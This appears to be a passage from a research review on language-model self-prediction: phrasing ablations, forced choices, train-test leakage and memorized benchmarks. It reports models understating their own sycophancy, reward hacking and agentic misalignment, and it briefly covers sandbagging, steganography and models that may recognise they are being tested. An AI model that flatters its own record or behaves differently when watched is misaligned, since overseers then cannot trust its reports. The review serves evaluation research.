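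Blandfort and Pawar tested these explanations with a phrasing ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the wording at a time. They tested every combination of the final question's subject and the grammatical person of the description before it. The third-person descriptions contain the same facts in the same order, at nearly the same length. When they showed models the exact test questions, they rewrote only the surrounding text.

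The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates for six smaller models. The figures come from the development data, so they are not directly comparable with the main test results.

| Description addresses | Question asks about | Description only | Exact questions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | "You" | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| "You" | AI agents | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| An AI assistant | "You" | 0.07 | 0.37 |
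| An AI assistant | AI agents | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the subject of the final question. Asking about "you" made almost no difference, whether models were given only a description (0.07 and 0.06) or the exact questions (0.37 and 0.38). The 95% confidence intervals for both differences are about ±0.07 or ±0.08.

The result with the exact questions is more informative, because with only a third-person description both correlations are so low that neither could have fallen much. Rewriting the description also reduced the generic question's correlation from 0.19 to 0.06, so Blandfort and Pawar call the third-person version a worse prompt rather than a purer one.

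When the description addressed the model as "you", asking about "you" lowered the correlation by 0.08 relative to the generic question (interval 0.01 to 0.16). The original generic control scored 0.18, almost the same as the 0.19 in the table, so changing the subject of the question was enough to produce the control's advantage, without its introduction or its reference to 100 agents.

### Policies instead of frequencies

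Models tend to answer "Would you do this?" by stating a policy and "How often would an AI agent do this?" by giving an estimate. In the ablation with second-person descriptions, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. When models saw individual test questions, they predicted zero for themselves and a higher figure for AI agents on 27% of them, and the reverse on 3%.

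In one case, a model answered that it would not give in to a user, which implies a 0% rate of giving in. When asked about AI assistants in general, the same model predicted a rate of 100% because assistants give a lot of weight to a user's confidence. The first answer may be a sincere statement of what the model is supposed to do, but it is a poor prediction of what the model does.

More explicit questions can make self-predictions worse. When Blandfort and Pawar told models how they measured reward hacking, including that it meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. Prompts that discouraged answers of zero or supplied typical rates consistently lowered the correlation between predictions and behavior.

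### The flattering shift

Questions about "you" also produce more flattering answers. Across six evaluations in which a high rate means misbehavior, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents when they had only a description, and 0.09 lower when they saw the exact questions. On Capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 0.07 and 0.02 higher for themselves, respectively, so the word "you" does not lower every estimate.

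Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change a correlation, so a correlation would not reveal a uniform bias of this kind. But predictions can't go below 0%, so a large enough downward bias can erase the ranking of conditions. Suppose a model predicts 30%, 50% and 70% for AI agents in three conditions. If it predicts 15 points less for itself, the correlation is unchanged, but if it subtracts 70 points, all its predictions about itself are 0%.

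A flattering answer can still be closer to the truth. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of predictions based on a description. Negative numbers mean the predictions were too low on average.

| Evaluation | Question about "you" | Question about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| τ²-bench policy | −12 | −5 |
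| MASK | −34 | −19 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 |

On reward hacking, the models were almost right about themselves on average and greatly overestimated AI agents. Across all nine evaluations, the generic question reduced the average bias from −19 to −7 points but slightly raised the average absolute error, from 25 to 27 points. With the exact questions shown, it reduced the bias from −9 to −2 points and raised the error from 23 to 24. The generic question therefore reduces systematic understatement but does not make individual predictions more accurate.

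A model's answers about itself also differ from its answers to the generic question by more than a constant. With second-person descriptions and the exact questions shown, the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.43 across conditions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore describe the generic question as an equally accurate replacement for the question about the model itself, rather than the same measure with the flattering shift removed. They added the analysis of that shift after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive and doesn't test a prediction made in advance.

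### Forced choices

A forced choice can recover information that a model's denials hide. Blandfort and Pawar describe two situations and ask the model which one is more likely to lead it to show the behavior, instead of asking for a rate. The model can then rank the situations without admitting to any particular rate. The average correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct self-report. On PropensityBench, where every model gave a constant denial when asked for a rate, the forced-choice correlation was 0.21.

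The advantage disappeared when models saw the exact questions (0.22 for forced choices and 0.24 for predicted rates). A forced choice also gives only a ranking, so an evaluator would not learn whether the model misbehaves in 2% of cases or 60%.

The order of the options can distort the result. If the riskier situation always came first, a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. Blandfort and Pawar therefore swap the order in half the runs, as the grammar study of 21 open models did. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each situation equally often, so its answers don't rank them.

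### When neutral answers are allowed

Whether a model is allowed to decline to choose can affect results as much as what it knows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 24 models by comparing the principles a model endorses in the abstract (stated preferences) with the preferences its choices imply (revealed preferences). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers.

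To measure stated preferences, Mahajan and colleagues asked models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supports certain values. Choosing an action counts as a win for its values and a loss for the values the other action supports. The researchers ranked 16 values by each method and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation.

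They tested three combinations of answer formats:

- Both questions forced a choice. Agreement varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- The abstract question also allowed "equal" and "depends", while the dilemmas still forced a choice. Agreement rose in most models, reaching about 0.7 for Llama.
- Both questions allowed neutral answers. For many models, agreement fell to around zero or below.

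The apparent relation between consistency and general capability also depended on the format. Among the 16 models with a capability score, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 with forced choices throughout, 0.58 with neutral answers allowed only in the abstract questions, and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed in both. Only the 0.58 correlation was statistically significant.

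Mahajan and colleagues exclude neutral answers from the rankings, which creates the same selection problem as excluding refusals. Models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. The rise in agreement may show that models act on their strong preferences, as the researchers argue, but it provides little information about the comparisons on which the models declined to choose. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, some made too few choices to produce a meaningful ranking, so the low agreement does not show that their behavior contradicts their values.

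A statement that truthfulness should come before privacy is also not a prediction, because a model could endorse that principle and correctly predict that it will sometimes break it. The study shows how strongly answer formats affect such comparisons, but it does not measure self-prediction.

### Averaging prompts and choosing among them

Averaging over several wordings reduces the influence of any one of them. Mahajan and colleagues used five templates for the abstract questions and presented every pair of values in both orders. If each wording shifted a result by about 10 points in a random direction, the average of five would typically be off by about 4.5 points. Averaging does not remove an error that all the wordings share, such as the flattering effect of the word "you".

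Wording can change a model's behavior as well as its prediction. Gondil found that GPT-5.2 behaved consistently across paraphrases of a request only 75% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for the Claude models. Evaluators should therefore score a prediction against behavior on the same wording.

Some models' self-assessments correlate negatively with their behavior. On sycophancy, Blandfort and Pawar found that some models rated themselves most resistant on the subjects where they gave in most. Such answers contain information, but a researcher has to reverse them to use it. Reversing every negative correlation after seeing the results would be misleading, because with 23 subjects, even predictions unrelated to behavior would then have an average correlation of about 0.17 by chance.

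Blandfort and Pawar instead learned the direction from some conditions and applied it to others. This raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.35 for forced choices between sycophancy situations with the exact questions shown. For most methods, it slightly lowered the average across evaluations, because their answers were already in the right direction and the procedure sometimes learned the wrong one. A user who takes an inverted answer at face value would still be misled.

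Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates scores in a similar way. To measure the gain, Blandfort and Pawar deliberately chose the best setting for each model and evaluation this way. The correlation rose by an average of 0.07 for self-report and 0.03 for forced choices. Their main results exclude this gain because they use settings chosen on the development data.

They treat 0.07 as an upper limit on what tuning could add, but it applies only to the settings tested. For self-report they tried just two, with and without a request to say how the model would actually act, and a completely different prompt could do better than either. Some of the gain is probably luck. If two useless prompts had correlations that varied independently by about 0.2 around zero, the better of the two would average 0.11.

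### Could a better prompt reveal self-knowledge?

A null result is always open to the objection that the researchers asked the wrong question. Random variation in the answers is not the problem here, because when Blandfort and Pawar split repeated predictions into two halves, the halves agreed with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95. But a model that always denies misbehaving would also be perfectly consistent, so reliability alone cannot show that the prompt was a good one.

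They therefore tried ways to make it easier for models to admit to sensitive behaviors. One was a list experiment, in which a model reports how many behaviors on a list it would show, without saying which. If the average count is 2.1 when the list leaves out the sensitive behavior and 2.4 when the list includes it, the implied rate of that behavior is 30%. Across four evaluations, the rates estimated this way had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behavior (interval −0.09 to 0.10).

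Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying misuse of tools on PropensityBench when the researchers phrased the question in slang and added that models do this all the time. Its predictions then correlated with its behavior at 0.47. The result replicated, but the same wording did not help the other models they tried. It shows that a standard prompt can fail to elicit usable information, but not that the information was specific to Llama 4 Maverick.

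Evidence from a different task strengthens the objection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to represent a concept, such as love, while it processed earlier text. They then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With a basic prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Across 24 combinations of wording and background text, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 84%.

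The best combination paired a vague question with meaningless filler text, a result that a theory of introspection gives no reason to expect. The document that helped Qwen reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Training can also suppress introspective reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), weakening a model's refusal behavior raised the introspection rate (the share of trials in which the model both detected and identified an injected concept) from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives also rose, from 0% to 7.3%.

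A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. However, a model's ability to detect an altered internal state is very different from knowledge of how often it gives in to users. The null result on behavior also held across several question forms, and showing models the exact test questions removed most of the ambiguity about what the researchers were asking, at least in evaluations with short exchanges.

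These checks make it unlikely that poor prompting explains the whole result, but they cannot rule out that an untried prompt would work better. To support the objection, researchers would need to choose a prompt using one dataset and show on another that it improves predictions about "you" more than predictions about AI agents in general.

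## Overlap between training and test behaviors

A model can learn patterns from its training examples that help on the test but aren't about itself. Suppose it learns that the second letter of the country names it produces is usually a vowel. If the test prompts are about animals, it can predict a vowel again and often be right, even though no animal prompts appeared in training.

In machine learning, leakage means that information about the test reaches a model during training. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that leakage makes results look too good. But according to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a dependence between training and test data is not leakage if the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. Researchers can therefore train and test a model on predicting the second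 character of its own responses if they claim only that it can make this prediction, but the overlap is a problem if they claim that the model has gained self-knowledge in general.

Four kinds of overlap matter for self-prediction:

| What training and test share | What a model can do without self-knowledge | Split or control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or near-identical prompts | Recall the answer from a training example | Remove near-copies and keep all versions of a prompt on one side of the split |
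| Behavior properties | Reuse a habit, such as guessing a vowel for the second character | Test on properties that never occur in training |
| Sibling datasets with similar answer frequencies | Repeat the most common training answer, or apply a rule learned from the sibling | Keep whole families of datasets out of training |
| Public benchmarks | Recall the correct answer and predict that it will give it | Write new questions, and compare with other models that know the benchmark |

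### Near-copies that filters miss

Exact copies are easy to find. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a collection of time-series datasets, computes a short code from the values of each series and looks for codes that occur in both the training and test files. The same method would find identical prompts, but it would treat "France, Japan, Portugal" and "Japan, France, Portugal" as unrelated, even though a model may well continue both lists with the same country.

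Reworded test questions in the training data cause a similar problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are texts that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

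Spiesberger and colleagues then finetuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed at 28% to 30%. They call this shallow generalization, meaning gains that extend to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Holding out half the questions at random would therefore not have revealed how narrow the improvement was. But the evidence from the detective puzzles is weak, because random guessing would score about 24% on them. In another experiment, training on rewritten programming problems raised the score on a related benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

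Self-prediction datasets have an additional source of near-copies, because one prompt can produce several questions about the model's answer. If a training example reveals that the second character of an answer is "o", a test question about the first word of the same answer is already partly answered. Researchers therefore need to split the data by prompt, not by question.

### How similar the 2024 datasets are

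Binder and colleagues trained and tested on different datasets, which largely rules out repeated prompts. But every behavior property in the test also occurs in training, and several datasets are closely related. For example, the country and animal lists have the same format and a one-word answer, and ARC and MMLU are both multiple-choice exams with mostly well-defined correct answers.

The wealth-seeking, power-seeking, short-term reward and survival-instinct dilemmas all come from one collection, Model-Written Evaluations. In one wealth-seeking example from training, a company can raise its prices significantly, which would be unfair to its customers. In one short-term reward example from the test, a company can boost the quarter's profits by cutting corners on quality. A model that has learned how it answers the first has good evidence of how it will answer the second.

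Training on a related dataset can improve a model's predictions of its test behavior in two ways. Suppose the model makes the cautious choice in 70% of the dilemmas in both datasets, and before training it predicts its choices at random and is right half the time. If it learns to always predict caution, its test accuracy rises to 70%, but its skill score is 0 because the majority-answer baseline is also 70%. The model could also learn to predict caution only when an option would harm customers. This rule gives different predictions for different dilemmas in the same dataset, so it can beat the baseline without introspection.

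Comparing accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets gives a rough idea of how much the overlap helps. After training, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 37.5% on new prompts from the training datasets and 37.3% on prompts from the held-out datasets. Either familiarity with a dataset helps little, or the held-out datasets are so similar to the training datasets that training helps almost as much on them. The datasets probably also have different baselines, so these two figures aren't enough to determine how much the overlap helps.

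A stricter test would exclude a whole category from training, such as lists or questions about characters, and then test the model on that category. Success would be much stronger evidence of general self-knowledge than the existing results, but failure would be hard to interpret, because a model may need some training on a type of question before it can use the information it has about itself.

### What a second model rules out

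Cross-prediction partly answers the objection about overlap. Binder and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same examples as Llama, so it could learn the same vowel habits, answer frequencies and rules about dilemmas. Overlap that helps both models equally therefore can't explain Llama's lead in accuracy.

But the second model controls for overlap only when measuring GPT-4o's lead over it. It doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's improvement after training came from overlap. The comparison also assumes that both models learn equally well from the shared examples, which is doubtful if the second model keeps describing its own behavior instead of GPT-4o's.

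An advantage in self-prediction on properties shared by training and test doesn't show that the ability extends to other properties. A model could have privileged access to only the first few characters of its output. Wide transfer doesn't establish privileged access either. The training by Karvonen and colleagues generalized to new sources of prompts and to a hint task the models weren't trained on, but it gave them no advantage in predicting themselves.

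### Tests further from the training task

Binder and colleagues tested for wider transfer on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues built to measure what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Its Predict Tokens task closely resembles self-prediction training, while the other tasks are less similar.

Practice with this style of question could raise scores by itself, so the researchers also trained a control version of GPT-4o on tasks similar to those used for self-prediction. The prompts for these tasks included worked examples, so the control could learn the tasks without introspection. The researchers tested each version with and without a "situating prompt", an introduction about the model's situation.

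| Version of GPT-4o | Total score | Total with situating prompt | Predict Tokens | Predict Tokens with situating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Control finetune | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Self-prediction training | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Self-prediction training improved Predict Tokens by 0.15, while the control training left it unchanged, so practice with similar tasks does not explain the gain. The total score rose by only 0.01 and finished slightly below the control's. If the total were a simple average of 15 tasks, the gain on Predict Tokens would account for that whole rise, so there is little sign of improvement on the other tasks.

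Even the gain on Predict Tokens does not necessarily come from privileged access, because the control model was not trained on records of GPT-4o's behavior. A better comparison would use another model that was trained to predict GPT-4o's behavior and then asked the same questions about GPT-4o.

The researchers also tried three tests from OpenAI's evaluation collection:

- On coordinating with copies of itself, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.05 to 0, which they still consider low.
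- On sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the trained model did worse than the control.
- On steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary text, it gained 1 percentage point over the control, which they dismiss as too small to matter.

These results provide less evidence about self-knowledge than the Situational Awareness Dataset does. Hiding a message, for instance, depends on having a way to encode it, as well as on any knowledge the model has of how a copy of itself would read it.

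### From single prompts to rates

In the 2026 replication by Blandfort and Pawar, training on single prompts barely improved predictions of rates. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates before and after this training, averaged over several evaluations.

| Model | Direct self-report | Predictions with the exact questions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
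| Qwen3-30B | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

The two declines in the last column need correcting. Gemma's trained behavior on DiscrimEval was too noisy to score, so its averages before and after training cover different evaluations. On the three evaluations scored both times, its correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.14. DeepSeek's results on individual evaluations average 0.27 after training, not 0.33. The corrected results still show no clear benefit from the training.

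Transfer in the other direction was also poor. Training on rates improved predictions of the tendency to say "yes" in held-out categories, but those came from the same collection as the training categories. On Llama's other evaluations, the average correlation for self-reported rates rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. This weak transfer resembles the shallow generalization in the experiment with reasoning problems.

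Training on rates did not consistently improve predictions when models were shown the exact questions, either. The average correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.25 to 0.21 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 0.40 to 0.35 for DeepSeek, but rose from 0.20 to 0.48 for Gemma. Blandfort and Pawar say Gemma improved only on PropensityBench, where the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72, but their results also show increases of between 0.14 and 0.23 on the other three evaluations. Gemma is therefore a possible exception to their conclusion that nothing transfers between single prompts and rates. Researchers would still need to check whether the training made Gemma's behavior more typical of other models, which could explain the gain.

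### A hypothesis about the failure to transfer

Blandfort and Pawar call the pattern grain-locking, where "grain" means the level of detail at which a question describes behavior. Their hypothesis is that a forward pass contains the next answer but not a rate over many situations, so training on rates can only teach a model to associate a type of question with a number. Besides comparing one overall estimate with the average of question-by-question predictions, they propose three tests:

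1. Have the model write its answer to each question before turning it into a prediction. An improvement would suggest that the model can simulate itself but does not do so unprompted.
2. Test models trained on single prompts and models trained on rates on both kinds of prediction. The hypothesis predicts almost no transfer either way.
3. Train a linear probe to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers. This could distinguish information that is absent from information the model has but does not report.

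Existing results already pose a problem for the hypothesis that single-prompt training improves self-simulation in general. When models see the exact questions, they predict their response to one question at a time, and the researchers average the predictions. If the hypothesis were true, training should have improved these predictions, but it barely did. Blandfort and Pawar reply that the model already processes each question when it predicts this way, and that the remaining difficulty is random variation in its behavior.

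Alternatively, the training may have taught models to predict only certain properties, such as the second word of an answer. Whether a model would give in to a user is a new property, and the test also involves a new kind of prediction. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers could train a model to predict whether it gives in on individual questions, then ask how often it gives in on new ones. This would change the prediction from single answers to an overall rate while keeping the behavior the same.

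### Splitting by group

A random split often makes the test too easy because related examples end up in both the training and test sets. In medical research, *REFORMS* recommends keeping all samples from one patient in the same set. Otherwise a model can recognize the patient instead of the disease. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* gives the same warning about recordings from one person, device or session, even when no two recordings are identical.

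Blandfort and Pawar group items to suit each evaluation. For DiscrimEval, they keep all decisions on a topic together. The sycophancy, capability and reward hacking evaluations all use MMLU subjects, so they split the subjects the same way for all three. Otherwise they could tune a method on a model's accuracy in law and then test it on the same model's sycophancy in law. For PropensityBench, they reserve every cybersecurity scenario for the test, which also checks whether methods work in a new domain.

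Splitting data by group can still put related examples in both the training and test sets. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage, found near-identical samples in different biomedical studies, so holding out a whole study does not guarantee that its samples are new. Similarly, wealth-seeking and short-term reward dilemmas may be related despite their different names. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* labels each split as leaking, clean or unknown, and "unknown" would often be the most accurate label for self-prediction datasets.

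### Frozen tests and claims fixed in advance

Researchers can also overfit to a test by trying many prompts and analyses and reporting only the ones that worked. A frozen test set prevents this if they make every choice on other data and score the test once. They can still choose afterwards which result to emphasize, so it helps to write down the claims before scoring.

Blandfort and Pawar set a numerical limit for each claim, usually by a fixed rule. For upper limits, they added 0.10 to the value from the development data. They also drafted the wording they would use if a claim failed. Three of their 13 expectations failed on the test split and one held only in part:

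| Expectation | Result on the test split | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage of a model's answers in fitting its own behavior is concentrated in PropensityBench and Capability (0.21 and 0.17 in development) | −0.11 and 0.03 | Failed |
| Basing generated scenarios on the exact test questions improves predictions (by 0.22 in development) | Change of −0.01, interval −0.11 to 0.09 | Failed |
| Any advantage of frontier models in self-report is below 0.05 | Difference of 0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.17 | Failed to establish the limit |
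| PropensityBench and τ²-bench policy have the highest self-specific shares | τ²-bench policy was first, PropensityBench fourth | Partly held |

The first failure matters most for self-knowledge because, without a separate test, 0.21 and 0.17 could have looked like evidence that models know themselves in two areas. PropensityBench has only ten test conditions, so large changes between splits are unsurprising. The average correlation for self-prediction with the exact questions was much more stable. It was 0.25 on both splits of the eight evaluations that have those questions.

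The second failure affects methods that have a model act in newly written scenarios instead of asking it for a prediction. Giving the scenario writer the exact questions lowered the correlation on agentic misalignment from 0.56 to 0.27. The writer copied the email inbox format but usually failed to recreate the pressure that led models to misbehave.

The researchers had no development data for agentic misalignment, so they used each method's most common setting from the other evaluations. They had run early self-report scripts on the agentic misalignment scenarios in a pilot, but they report that the pilot did not influence any choice of settings.

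### Memorized benchmarks

A frozen split keeps researchers from tuning on the test questions, but the models may already have seen those questions in training, since ARC, MMLU and all nine evaluations in the 2026 study are public. Memorization can raise both a model's self-prediction score and the baseline.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly and predicts with 80% accuracy whether each answer will be correct. The majority-answer baseline, which always predicts "correct", is 70% accurate, so the model's skill is 0.33. If the model then memorizes most of the answers, it might get 95 right and predict success every time. Its prediction accuracy and the baseline would both rise to 95%, so its skill would fall to 0.

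The majority-answer baseline does not account for every effect of memorization. Suppose the same model predicts whether its choice will be either A or C, rather than B or D, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options. The baseline is about 50%, but the model can be right about 95% of the time by recalling the correct answers, for a skill of 0.9. Another model that has memorized the benchmark could predict the choices about as well, so cross-prediction would reveal the problem. But if only the target model has memorized the benchmark, its advantage over the other model may come from memorization rather than privileged access.

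Blandfort and Pawar argue that familiarity with public tests should make self-prediction easier, which strengthens their finding that it is poor. They acknowledge that this familiarity can also make the outside predictors look better. Shared memorization could partly explain why the cross-model mean predicts Capability so well. If models have memorized the same subjects, they differ less from one another, which leaves less self-knowledge to detect. Comparing a question about "you" with one about AI agents avoids much of this problem, because the same model sees the same familiar material both times.

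Familiarity can affect behavior as well as predictions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the 24 agentic misalignment conditions, each sampled 20 times. They may be well behaved in such situations, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. The study's controls cannot distinguish these explanations.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshing benchmarks or drawing their questions at random from a growing pool. This should be easier for self-prediction than for most tests, because the correct prediction is whatever the model does. Researchers can write new lists and dilemmas without an answer key, then run the model on them to get the labels.
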